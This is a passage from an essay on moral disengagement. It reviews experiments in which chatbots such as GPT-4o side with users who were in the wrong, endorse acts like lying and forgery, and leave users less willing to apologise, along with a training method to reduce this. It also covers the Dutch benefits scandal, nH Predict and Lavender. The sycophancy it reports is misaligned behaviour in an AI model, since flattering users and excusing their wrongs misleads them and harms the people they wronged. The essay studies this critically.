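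When Cheng and colleagues asked the models for only a verdict on the Reddit posts, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average. When the models could answer freely, they did so in 56%. One writer had left bags of rubbish hanging from a tree because the park had no bins. GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable" and blamed the park. A model that guessed at random would have sided with the writer about 50% of the time. Because every post had the same correct answer by Reddit's standard, these rates alone don't show whether the models were biased towards users or had poor moral judgement.

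On the sentences about harmful acts, the models endorsed the act in an average of 47% of the replies that took a clear side, with individual models ranging from 22% to 71%. They took no clear side in 64% to 92% of cases, and explicitly endorsed the act in about 10% of all replies. That is still a lot for acts such as forging signatures and lying.

### How the advice affected people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined that they had written one of four Reddit posts. In one post, a man tells his family at Christmas that his wife is pregnant, three weeks after his sister-in-law had a miscarriage. The sister-in-law finds out and cries for the rest of the day. Reddit users had judged against all four writers, but GPT-4o had sided with them. Each participant read a reply that either sided with the writer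 or judged against them.

In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o over eight turns. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to regard the participant's behaviour either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Both versions were polite and sympathetic.

Participants rated how far they had been in the right, on a scale from 1 to 7. They also rated whether they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change aspects of themselves so that it would not happen again. The researchers averaged these three answers to measure willingness to repair the relationship. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were after affirming replies than after critical ones, with 95% confidence intervals.

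| Experiment | Participants | Being "in the right" | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral wording | 804 | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) |
| Imagined conflict, reply said to come from an AI or a person | 801 | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |

The effects were smallest in the real conflicts, where participants presumably already had firmer opinions. A difference of one point on a seven-point scale is still large after a single short chat.

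Neither friendly wording nor telling participants that the reply came from an AI made a significant difference to either rating. Disclosing the source also made no difference in the die-rolling study. Participants trusted a supposedly human adviser more than an AI, but the AI influenced them just as much. In the second experiment, affirmation had a stronger effect on participants who thought the adviser was objective.

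These ratings all measure intentions, and someone who says they should apologise may never do it. The closest measure of behaviour was a message that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault in the message, compared with 50% of those who had read affirmation. Nobody received the messages, so apologising had no consequences for participants. Sending a real apology would be harder, and the difference between the groups may shrink when people have to face the reader.

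### Possible mechanisms

Cheng and colleagues found results that suggest some of the mechanisms in Bandura's theory, although they did not set out to test it. In the live chats, the affirming chatbot mentioned the other person less often than the critical one did. According to the preprint, it raised that person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its replies. This is closest to distortion of consequences, since a user who does not think about the other person can easily overlook the harm. It is weaker evidence of dehumanisation, because leaving somebody out of a conversation does not deny their human qualities, though it does remove the kind of information that restrained the supervisors in Bandura's shock experiment.

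The wording of individual replies suggests other mechanisms. One user had spent two years pretending to a girlfriend to be unemployed. In a reply that Stanford (2026) published, a model used a euphemism for this, "unconventional", and a moral justification, attributing it to "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship". In the affirming reply about the pregnancy, the statement that emotions can be unpredictable moves attention from the man's timing to his sister-in-law's feelings. Bandura might have classed GPT-4o's complaint about the park's missing bins as attribution of blame, because he included blaming circumstances in that mechanism.

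Displacement of responsibility explains these cases less well, because the users had already acted and could not claim that the chatbot had made the decision. They could still let it judge the decision for them, as some users in *Who's in Charge?* did. An adviser who seems objective has more influence, which is consistent with users handing over that judgment, but also with the simpler explanation that people take an impartial opinion more seriously.

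None of this shows that participants morally disengaged. Cheng and colleagues did not ask how guilty participants felt, or whether they had thought they were in the wrong before the chat. A higher rating of being "in the right" could reflect the change of judgement that disengagement involves. But the researchers deliberately asked for conflicts in which reasonable people could take either side, such as leaving a sibling out of a small party, so participants who decided they had done nothing wrong may have been correct.

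The insurance employee's case would be a better test. If the employee still thought after an affirming chat that the company owed the money, but no longer felt bad about refusing to pay, that would be good evidence of disengagement. The statement about changing oneself came closest to measuring self-reproach in Cheng and colleagues' study, but the published results combine it with the statements about apologising and making amends.

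### The missing comparison

Every participant in the three experiments received either affirmation or criticism, so the results cannot show what people would have thought without advice. The affirming replies may have made people more self-righteous. Or people may have already thought they were right, and only the critical replies changed their minds.

In the live chats, the difference of about one point was reported as an increase of roughly 25%, which implies average ratings of about 5.2 after affirmation and 4.2 after criticism. The same calculation gives 5.3 and 3.3 for the first experiment and 5.1 and 3.6 for the second. The estimated ratings after affirmation are almost the same each time, while those after criticism vary. We would expect this if people usually start out thinking that they were mostly right and criticism moves them by different amounts, but confirming it would require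 a group that received no advice.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that participants often read "neutral" replies as approval. A group that received no reply would have avoided this problem. The affirming chatbot was at least realistic. When the researchers had GPT-4o and GPT-5 continue the same conversations without instructions to take a side, the models endorsed users at rates much closer to the affirming chatbot's than the critical one's.

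Most work on sycophancy, including *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), measures what models do, which leaves this question about people open. The best evidence on it comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), which included a group without a chatbot. The 1,500 participants each made ten of 30 decisions, such as how much money to share with a stranger or contribute to a group. They first said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone, chatted with an ordinary AI model, or chatted with one that the researchers had instructed to be more sycophantic.

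The ordinary model was sycophantic. It made 63% more arguments for the participant's initial leaning than against it, and its language was agreeable and flattering. Even so, it moved choices away from the initial leanings. The gap in choices between people who had leaned in opposite directions was 0.22 standard deviations smaller than among people who decided alone. The effect did not differ significantly between moral and other decisions. The more sycophantic model reduced the gap less, but did not widen it. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82% expected the ordinary model to push people further apart.

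Conlon and Schwardmann think the model gave enough useful information to outweigh its flattery. Participants who used it were more accurate on tasks with a correct answer, which supports this. A flattering adviser that makes three arguments for a selfish choice and two against may still mention something the person had not considered.

This is good evidence that a biased adviser can be better than none, but it does not refute Cheng and colleagues. Someone asking about a quarrel may have a past act to defend, while someone deciding how much to give a stranger has not done anything wrong yet. In both studies, more sycophancy left people closer to where they had started. Moving away from one's initial leaning is also not always a moral improvement, since the gap between selfish and generous people could shrink because the generous gave less rather than because the selfish gave more.

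### Reddit as a moral standard

The audit treats Reddit's verdict as correct, but the people who vote on r/AmITheAsshole are hardly a representative sample, and they may enjoy condemning strangers. In a July 2026 letter to Science, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University accepted the experiments' causal findings but questioned the human baselines. According to the extracts in Simanaitis's *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026), Meng pointed out that people flatter each other too, and that popular comments and expert answers may not resemble real-life advice. Meng also worried that less sycophantic systems might seem less empathetic.

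Cheng and colleagues replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that the right comparison depends on the role people expect AI to play. They argued that many users treat it as a neutral outside opinion, so the judgement of strangers with no stake in the quarrel is a reasonable standard. They got similar results using the judgements of paid online workers. They left open whether friends would be more or less flattering than chatbots.

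Friends may well flatter as much as chatbots do, but they have restraints that a chatbot lacks. A friend often knows the other person in the dispute, may hear their side later, and has to live with the consequences of bad advice.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran a different test that doesn't rely on Reddit, using pairs of posts that describe the same quarrel, each from one party's point of view. Before any special training, the models they tested told *both* parties that they were not in the wrong in 62.9% of pairs. It is hard to believe that neither party was at fault in nearly two thirds of these quarrels, although that is sometimes the case, and a model that sees only one account cannot know what the writer left out. Random guessing, the doubt raised earlier, doesn't explain the result, because it would clear both parties in only about a quarter of pairs.

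### Whether users want to be flattered

In all three of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants rated the affirming replies 9% to 15% better. They also trusted the affirming adviser more and were more willing to return to it. Companies train models partly on users' ratings, so if users rate agreement highly, training will produce more of it. In a letter, Meng calls sycophancy a "predictable by-product" of such training. Sycophancy could also be profitable, and developers have little commercial reason to remove a feature that brings users back.

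Users may not know that they are rewarding flattery. Some participants described the affirming chatbot as fair or objective. In the live chats, they mentioned objectivity in 7% of their written comments about the affirming version and 8% of those about the critical one, a difference that was not significant. An employee who wants an impartial opinion on the burst-pipe claim could therefore choose a flattering chatbot without realizing it.

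Conlon and Schwardmann found that participants thought the more sycophantic model was less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. This is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' result, because Cheng and colleagues compared affirmation with condemnation, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared ordinary flattery with extra flattery. People may like about as much affirmation as current models provide. If so, market pressure would not make models more or less sycophantic.

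### Newer models and real conversations

Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies, far more than the 11 models in the original audit. On average, the 54 models were about as sycophantic as the ordinary model in the experiment, with no clear trend over time. But this comparison measures whether a model favours a user's plan in an economic decision, and a model could be even-handed about investments but still excuse lying to a girlfriend.

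Newer models can still fail the older tests. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained four small models to be less sycophantic, including Granite 4.1, which IBM released in 2026. Before that training, the four sided with the writer in an average of 75% of Reddit posts where the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong. These models have far fewer parameters than the leading commercial chatbots, so the figure is not an estimate for those chatbots.

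The audits give a model a single message from a stranger, whereas a regular user's chatbot may remember months of conversation. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Calacci (2025) tested whether this difference matters, using two weeks of real interactions from 38 people. Models generally became more agreeable when they had information about the user. Profiles of what a system remembers about a person had the largest effect, raising agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models became more likely to reflect a user's viewpoint only when they could infer it accurately. Tests with single messages may therefore understate how much a chatbot agrees with the people who use it most.

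The sample was small, and it shows how models respond to real users but not how often those users ask for moral approval. To learn what happens to those who do ask, researchers would need to follow them over time and find out whether they apologised. Conlon and Schwardmann's study is somewhat reassuring, because participants who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than others did. But Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which sycophantic AI made conversations with other people feel more effortful and less satisfying over time.

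### Training a model to consider the other person

In October 2026, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues published a training method based on the idea that models are sycophantic partly because they consider only the user. The model first lists the people whom a situation affects and picks the three most relevant. In one example, a researcher wanted to use AI to write their conference reviews, and the model picked the people who wrote the papers, the conference official in charge of the reviews, and the researcher's partner. The model then writes ten possible replies, some from these people's points of view. A fixed copy of the model judges whether the user and each of the others could accept each reply. Training teaches the model to prefer replies that everyone can accept over those that somebody would veto.

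The method uses no human verdicts on who was right. Averaged over the four small models, it changed the results as follows:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Endorses a harmful act | 34.4% | 3.4% |
| Sides with a writer whom Reddit judged to be in the wrong | 75.0% | 34.1% |
| Clears both parties to the same quarrel | 62.9% | 26.6% |

The training also made the researchers' main test model wrongly condemn more Reddit writers. Further rounds of training kept lowering its endorsement of users, so a developer who trained for too long could end up with a model that is too critical of them. And because the model generates the other people's reactions itself, those reactions may be stereotyped.

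Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also trained a model to be neutral, which worked badly. When a user admitted to cheating on a girlfriend, the neutral model told them their feelings were valid and did not address the cheating. The model that had considered other people called the cheating a betrayal of trust. The insurance employee could use a neutral reply such as "These decisions are difficult" as an excuse almost as easily as praise.

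Warning users does not seem an adequate substitute. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite another 2026 study in which labels saying a model was sycophantic changed what people thought of the model, but did not reliably reduce its influence on whether they felt they were right or wanted to make amends.

They did not test their own models on people, so it is unknown whether the training would make users more willing to apologise. Researchers could find out by repeating Cheng and colleagues' live-chat experiment, replacing the two opposed chatbots with the same model before and after training, and adding a group that receives no advice.

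## Inquiries, lawsuits and testimony about systems in use

People have acted on software that selected Dutch families for fraud checks, predicted when American patients would leave a nursing home, and reportedly listed people in Gaza for the Israeli army to bomb. Unlike choices made in an experiment, these decisions can lead to people losing money, medical care or their lives. The strength of the evidence varies widely among the three systems. Official bodies have made findings about the Dutch one, the American one is the subject of an unfinished lawsuit, and much of the public account of the Israeli one comes from anonymous officers whom the army contradicts.

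### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated how the tax authority handled the data of households receiving state help with childcare costs, which numbered about 583,000 at the time. From 2013, the tax authority used a "risk classification model" to choose which applications to examine closely. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) says the model scored applications by their risk of inaccuracy. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, dual nationality and low income were both big risk indicators.

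The model determined which parents a civil servant would check further, but did not itself refuse anyone's benefit. The civil servant received no explanation of why a score was high, according to Amnesty International. An unexplained score is much like a "probable neglect" flag on a claims screen, because the official begins with a suspicion and cannot tell what it is based on.

DutchNews' *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021) reports that the Dutch authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay thousands of euros. The Raad van State, the highest administrative court, upheld rulings against them.

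The Dutch data protection authority concluded that the tax office should have deleted its records of dual nationality in 2014, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). In May 2018 the tax office still held them for more than 1.4 million people. The regulator called this processing "unlawful, discriminatory and therefore improper", in IAPP's translation, and fined the Minister of Finance €2.75 million in its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021). The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights analysed all the applications from 2014 and 2018 and found that the tax office was up to twice as likely to select parents of foreign descent for checks, according to NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022). BTW Media reports that a parliamentary inquiry concluded that the state had violated fundamental principles of the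 rule of law, and that a later one found failures in the executive, the legislature and the judiciary. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

These conditions resemble those Bandura described. The work passed from a model to an official and then to a court, so officials and judges could each regard the decision as partly someone else's. An uneasy official could also have taken reassurance from the judges who kept approving the demands for repayment. Amnesty International adds that the tax authority had to prove its system was efficient, which gave it a reason to recover as much money as possible whether or not the accusations were true. But the findings about what these institutions did do not establish what individual officials told themselves, so matching the officials to any of the eight mechanisms would be guesswork.

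Many officials may have shown automation bias, trusting the model's score instead of checking it. An official who took a high score as a reliable sign of fraud, and then read an incomplete form as confirmation, would have thought they were protecting public money and seen no wrongdoing of their own to excuse. The outcome could be discriminatory even if no official was prejudiced, because the model selected the files before officials saw them.

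### Predicted discharge dates in American insurance

Case managers at the American company naviHealth had a job much like the insurance employee's. They handled care for older people on Medicare Advantage, a scheme in which private insurers provide publicly funded health cover. Many of these patients go to a nursing home to recover after leaving hospital, and the insurer decides how long to pay for the stay. UnitedHealth Group, the largest insurer in the scheme, began using naviHealth's services in 2019 and bought the company in 2020.

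Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news outlet STAT, investigated naviHealth's software, nH Predict, using internal documents and interviews with former employees. The software compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with records of six million earlier patients. It then estimates the patient's length of stay and gives a target date for discharge. For Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, it estimated 16.6 days. Her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, although her medical notes showed that she could not dress herself or go to the bathroom without help. A federal judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and concluded that it owed her thousands of dollars. (This was in 2019, before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth, and Walter had a different insurer.)

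UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) states that case managers may approve further care, but only a physician may refuse to pay for it. NaviHealth employs about 2,000 case managers, whom it calls care coordinators, and about 122 such physicians. According to the company, coordinators use nH Predict to plan for a patient's discharge and help schedule reviews, while physicians apply Medicare's rules to each patient without relying on the tool.

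Former employees told Ross and Herman that they had much less freedom than this suggests. Case managers decided whether to press for more care or recommend a denial, and naviHealth compared their patients' stays with the software's predictions. The target was to be within 3% of the predicted days in 2022 and within 1% in 2023. Under the 2023 target, if the prediction for ten patients was 100 days in total, they could stay 101 days before the case manager missed the target. One case manager had 27 patients and had recently had 40 in a week.

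Former staff said that they could be disciplined or fired for missing the target, even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said that naviHealth fired her for missing her performance goals, including this target, and for late paperwork, which she attributed to her caseload. The company replied that the target was one of several measures and did not apply to individual patients. If the former employees are right, nH Predict was nearly binding on staff, even though it was called advisory.

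### The lawsuit against UnitedHealth

Patients and the estates of deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. Their allegations are set out in *Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026). A judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ruled on that motion in *Order* (2026). The table separates each side's assertions from the court's decisions.

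| Question | Patients' allegation | UnitedHealth's reply | Court's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did nH Predict decide who lost coverage? | Its "recommendations" dictated decisions. | Only physicians deny care, and they do not rely on it. | None yet |
| Could staff depart from it? | UnitedHealth disciplined or dismissed those who did. | It does not give staff incentives to use the tool to deny care. | None yet, but UnitedHealth must hand over records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators. |
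| Did UnitedHealth break its contracts? | It promised decisions by clinical staff and physicians, then used software. | It denies this. | The claim may proceed. The court dismissed most of the others because federal Medicare law overrides them. |

On 1 September, the court gave the patients until 14 October to disclose their expert witnesses (*Minute Entry*, 2026). UnitedHealth denied the allegations again in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, and pointed out that the court had not certified the case as a class action. By late September 2026, no court had ruled on whether nH Predict decided anyone's coverage.

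The often-repeated 90% error rate for nH Predict is also an allegation. Potter (2026) explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that the complaint bases this figure on the share of challenged denials that were reversed. According to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appealed. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among everyone else could be much lower. It could also be high, since some patients were too ill to appeal.

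### What case managers said about responsibility

When relatives screamed at her, Lynch got used to telling them, in Ross and Herman's paraphrase, that she was just a messenger, a middleman, and that a physician made the final decision. Bandura expected people in the middle of a hierarchy to talk like this. Her statement was true, because case managers could not deny care, but it left out their power to recommend a denial.

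Lynch was also speaking to other people. Her description of her feelings suggests that her self-sanctions still worked. A manager once told her to ask whether a nursing home had trained a 78-year-old man to get up and down stairs on his bottom, so that he could go home on time. Lynch "felt terrible" asking. She also found it hard to look patients in the eye when they knew that her visit meant their funding was about to end.

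Another former employee said, "I'm part of this gear that's turning, that's grinding out savings." The gear image fits diffusion of responsibility, but the same person had just accepted responsibility by saying "I'm doing that". These employees seem to have felt bad about doing work they thought was wrong, which is some evidence against assuming that people must disengage before they will act on a harmful recommendation.

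Language closer to the mechanisms appears in the company's documents and in what managers said:

- One document listed the 1% target as a way to "ensure appropriate utilization". This could be a euphemism for ending payment on schedule, but "utilization" is also the ordinary term in American health insurance.
- A supervisor answered complaints about wrongful denials by saying that poor decisions were inevitable with so many complicated cases. Blaming the volume of work comes close to attribution of blame.
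- The executive in charge of naviHealth's division said that people would generally rather be at home. This is moral justification if someone uses it about a patient they believe is not ready to leave. Otherwise it is a fair point, and one former case manager supported the software for the same reason.
- Staff were to answer nursing homes that objected to a discharge with "Why would this patient be any different?" The company says the document aimed to draw out evidence. A case manager who used the question to end the discussion would be treating the patient as an average, which is a mild relative of dehumanisation.

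People in offices therefore do use the language of disengagement, and the conditions for it exist there too. It is much harder to judge how many people at naviHealth disengaged. Someone at peace with their work has little reason to talk to a reporter, so interviews with unhappy former staff probably underrepresent the people whom Bandura's theory describes. Former employees also have reason to exaggerate how troubled they were at the time.

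### Lavender

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’*, published in 2024 with the news site Local Call, reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as potential bombing targets. The sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had served during the war in Gaza and worked with such systems, according to Dawn. The journalist Yuval Abraham said in +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide* that Lavender ranked everyone in Gaza by how likely they were to be a militant.

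The officers said that the army relied almost completely on Lavender in the first weeks of the war, when the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians. Officers had sweeping approval to adopt its lists and did not have to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the system had chosen someone. One source, who said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp", reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. According to +972 Magazine, the army knew at the time that the system made errors in about 10% of cases.

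At 20 seconds each, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If the error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people on it should not have been there. Confirming that a target was male would have caught only the women among them.

The army contradicts this account. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, it "outright rejects" the claim that it had any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes, and says that "analysts must conduct independent examinations" to verify targets. The army had earlier acknowledged using automatic tools to produce targets quickly. However, The Conversation cites an earlier report in which an Israeli intelligence official said that human review of every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all".

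Some analysts may have barely verified targets, as testimony describes, even if a rule required them to do so. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) also finds the rule and the testimony partly consistent, and asks whether anyone properly vetted targets between the machine's initial analysis and the strike. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the army gives them access to its systems.

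The phrase "rubber stamp" is the closest thing in these reports to displacement of responsibility, because it implies that the real decision was made elsewhere. If officers had been free to reject targets and still told themselves that, it would have been an excuse. But the source may have been criticising the procedure, or describing it accurately. Officers could also have shifted responsibility onto commanders instead of the software, since the army approved the use of the lists.

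Some of the testimony shows the opposite of moral disengagement. One source avoided euphemism, calling the army's wider use of AI to generate targets a "mass assassination factory". Abraham told Democracy Now! that members of the military he had spoken to were "shocked by committing atrocities". They may have felt this at the time, or they may have excused themselves during the war's first weeks and condemned themselves later. The second possibility would fit Ogunfowora and colleagues' finding that people more prone to moral disengagement report more guilt after misconduct.

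### Targets, fear, haste and trust

Fear of punishment explains much of what the naviHealth staff described. One patient's daughter recalled a case manager telling her, "You have to stay in your lane or else." Someone who recommends a denial to keep their job may know that it is wrong. But fear can become an excuse if the person starts to think that anyone with those targets would do the same and stops feeling responsible. Participants in the hotel and drone experiments felt less responsible when they seemed to have little choice, and a case manager under threat of dismissal may have been right to feel less responsible too.

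Lack of time could make people behave the same way without any change in conscience. A case manager with 40 patients cannot read every file properly, and 20 seconds is too short to examine evidence about anyone. Potter describes a lawsuit alleging that another insurer, Cigna, had a system that let doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second. If that is true, the doctors could not have considered the patients at all. They might still have needed an excuse for agreeing to work that way, so people with no time to make a moral decision about each case may still have made one earlier.

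Automation bias explains the conduct of some of these people better than others. It does not explain that of one naviHealth case manager, who was "instantly skeptical" when the software estimated a 17-day stay for a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure and kidney disease. The physicians are harder to assess. Two days before Walter's payment ended, a naviHealth medical director cited the 16.6-day estimate when asserting that she no longer qualified. The director may have trusted the number too much or used it to support a conclusion reached another way.

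Excessive trust also does not fully explain the use of Lavender. An officer who knew about the 10% error rate could still have trusted each result, since nine in ten were supposedly right. But anyone who thought about the whole list would have known that it included people with little or no connection to a militant group. To continue, an officer would have needed a reason to accept those people's deaths, which could have been a sincere view about the war or a form of moral disengagement.

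These explanations differ in what staff believed about a case when they decided it and how they felt about the decision. An official who thought a family was guilty was mistaken. A case manager who recommended a denial despite thinking the patient needed more care, and felt terrible about it, was probably afraid. One who did the same but felt fine because "the physician decides" would be clearly disengaged.

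### Whether people would have acted better without the systems

Even clear evidence of disengagement would not show that the software caused it. Insurers refused valid claims long before they had algorithms. The Dutch parliament's later inquiry placed the benefits scandal in a longer history of increasingly harsh fraud policy, so officials choosing files by hand might have treated parents just as badly.

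According to a US Senate report cited by the patients suing UnitedHealth, the company's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. The judge mentioned the increase when deciding that documents about the investigation were relevant, but has not ruled on what caused it. UnitedHealth began using naviHealth in July 2019, bought it the following May, and then standardised staff training. By 2022 it was measuring case managers against the 3% target. Several other changes accompanied the software, and any of them could have raised the denial rate.

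Former employees offer a more useful comparison, because some worked at naviHealth both before and after UnitedHealth's Optum division bought it. They had used nH Predict throughout, and several found it helpful for understanding what patients needed. They said the trouble began when new managers turned its estimate into a deadline. "That was very different from before we were owned by Optum," one said. Their memories of a former employer may be unfair, and the company's rapid growth may also have contributed. Still, if the same software had such different effects under different managers, how managers had staff use the estimate mattered more than the estimate itself.

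The software still mattered, because a system can increase the harm people do even if it has no effect on their consciences. Managers could not have held staff to within 1% of a predicted number of days if the software had not produced a prediction for every patient. +972 Magazine reports that the army's AI systems generated targets far faster than people could. Without those systems, officers might have been equally willing to approve strikes on weak evidence, but they would have had fewer names to approve.

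The records that UnitedHealth must hand over could be better evidence than the former employees' recollections. They cover how the company evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators and physicians as far back as November 2017, before it used nH Predict. If they also include how often coordinators recommended longer stays, lawyers could check whether coordinators did so less often for equally ill patients each time the target tightened.

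## Attempts to reduce moral disengagement

An insurer that wanted its staff to stop making excuses for wrongly refusing claims could train them to recognise excuses, remind them to be honest, give them a chatbot that questions their reasoning, or redesign the claims software. Researchers have tested training with schoolchildren and athletes, and reminders with thousands of volunteers. They have hardly begun to test chatbots for this purpose, and most proposals for redesigning software are based on indirect evidence.

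### Training people to recognise excuses

Bustamante and Chaux (2014), in *Reducing moral disengagement mechanisms*, randomly assigned three classrooms of Colombian pupils (116 in total, with an average age of 14.6) to two programmes and a control group. One class had lessons based on critical thinking and social regulation (roughly, pupils keeping one another in check). Another had lessons based on persuasion and "behavioural journalism", which presents real people's stories as models to follow. Pupils in the critical thinking class became less likely to accept moral justifications and less morally disengaged about stealing, compared with both of the other classes.

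This is encouraging, but with one classroom per condition, a good teacher or an influential group of friends could have produced the same result.

A larger set of trials concerns doping in sport. An athlete who takes a banned substance might say that everybody does it, that the coach told them to, or that it is only "juice". Kavussanu, Hurst and colleagues (*A moral intervention reduces doping likelihood in British and Greek athletes*, 2021) randomly assigned 33 clubs with 303 athletes to one of two programmes, each with six one-hour sessions in small groups. In the moral programme, athletes heard about real dopers and their excuses, argued against those excuses, and considered how doping affects other people. They also discussed honesty, fairness and what their team considered acceptable. The other programme gave information about rules, drug tests, health risks, supplements, nutrition and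 whistleblowing.

Before and after the sessions, athletes imagined that a teammate had told them about an effective banned substance and that nobody would catch them using it. They rated how likely they were to take it, from 1 to 7. They also rated six excuses for doping and how guilty they would feel about it.

| Rating | Average change | Change in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of doping | −0.65 | −0.46 |
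| Moral disengagement | −0.51 | −0.56 |
| Expected guilt | +0.49 | +0.35 |

All three changes lasted throughout the six-month follow-up. The rise in guilt is important because a programme could also reduce disengagement by persuading people that doping is fine, which would leave them nothing to excuse. These athletes expected to feel worse about doping, so their standards had probably not weakened.

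However, the information programme changed the ratings about as much as the moral one did, which Kavussanu and colleagues had not expected. The trial was too small to rule out a moderate difference between the two. The researchers suggest that the information programme's session on whistleblowing also carried a moral message, because athletes heard from people who had reported doping and described doing so as "the right thing to do". The result may also be partly due to the questionnaire, which includes the excuse that doping does not really hurt anyone. An athlete who has just spent an hour learning about the health risks may reject that statement because they know more, not because they have become less willing to make excuses.

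*A psychological intervention reduces doping likelihood in British and Greek athletes* (2021) compared a psychological programme with an information programme. Both reduced moral disengagement, but the psychological programme raised expected guilt more. The trial had no untreated group, so the athletes' answers might have changed anyway. Kavussanu, Rubaltelli and colleagues (2024) included one in *A Psychological Intervention Reduces Doping Likelihood in Italian Athletes*, a trial with 121 athletes from 15 clubs. Moral disengagement fell after both programmes, relative to clubs that received neither, and the difference remained two months later. Giving people the facts therefore seems to produce much of the effect, though confronting their excuses may add something.

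None of these trials measured whether anyone took drugs. After six hours of discussing doping, athletes know which answers the researchers hope to see, even on an anonymous questionnaire. Kavussanu and colleagues cite experiments that give better evidence that excuses matter. Scenarios that encouraged moral disengagement made athletes say they were more likely to dope, though these experiments did not measure actual doping either.

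The amount of training may matter too. According to Kavussanu and colleagues, a single session run by UK Athletics slightly reduced athletes' stated likelihood of doping, but the effect had disappeared three months later. An insurer that showed its staff a short ethics video once a year might also achieve little. If the athletes' results carry over to claims handling, the insurer could start by giving staff information, such as what happens to households after it wrongly refuses their claims.

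### Reminders and promises

A reminder costs much less than six hours of training, and a claims program could display one before every decision. The best-known evidence for reminders is a 2008 experiment by Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely. Participants reported how many number puzzles they had solved and could earn more by exaggerating. Those who had just tried to recall the Ten Commandments claimed 1.45 fewer solutions on average than those who had recalled ten books they read at school. The researchers' explanation resembled Bandura's theory. They proposed that people cheat only as much as they can while still thinking well of themselves, and that a moral reminder lowers that limit.

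Twenty-five laboratories repeated the experiment with 5,786 people, following a preregistered plan, and did not reproduce the result. In the main analysis of the *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, people who had recalled the commandments claimed 0.11 *more* solutions than the others, a difference easily explained by chance. Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted* reports that in 2024 the journal that had published the original paper issued an expression of concern about whether its results could be replicated.

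Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, found no effect on honesty from having people sign a declaration of honesty at the top of a form instead of at the bottom. They ran five related experiments and a large replication of one experiment from a 2012 paper, which had reported that people fill in tax and insurance forms more honestly if they sign at the top. All five researchers who wrote the 2012 paper, including Mazar and Ariely, took part in the later work. The journal later retracted the 2012 paper over concerns about fabricated data and credited evidence from the bloggers at Data Colada in its notice, as Retraction Watch reports.

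A general reminder repeats what people who disengage morally already believe and doesn't address their excuse. A claims handler can agree with "Remember to be fair" and still use the excuse that the policyholder will manage. This may also be why honest advice failed in the die-rolling experiments.

Asking people to promise honesty has worked better. *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 21,506 people in Britain and the United States played a game where they could make real money by evading tax. Some first took one of 21 honesty oaths that expert researchers had proposed and selected. Ten oaths raised compliance by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best nearly halved evasion. The other eleven made no significant difference. Neither experts nor lay people correctly predicted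 which oaths would work best.

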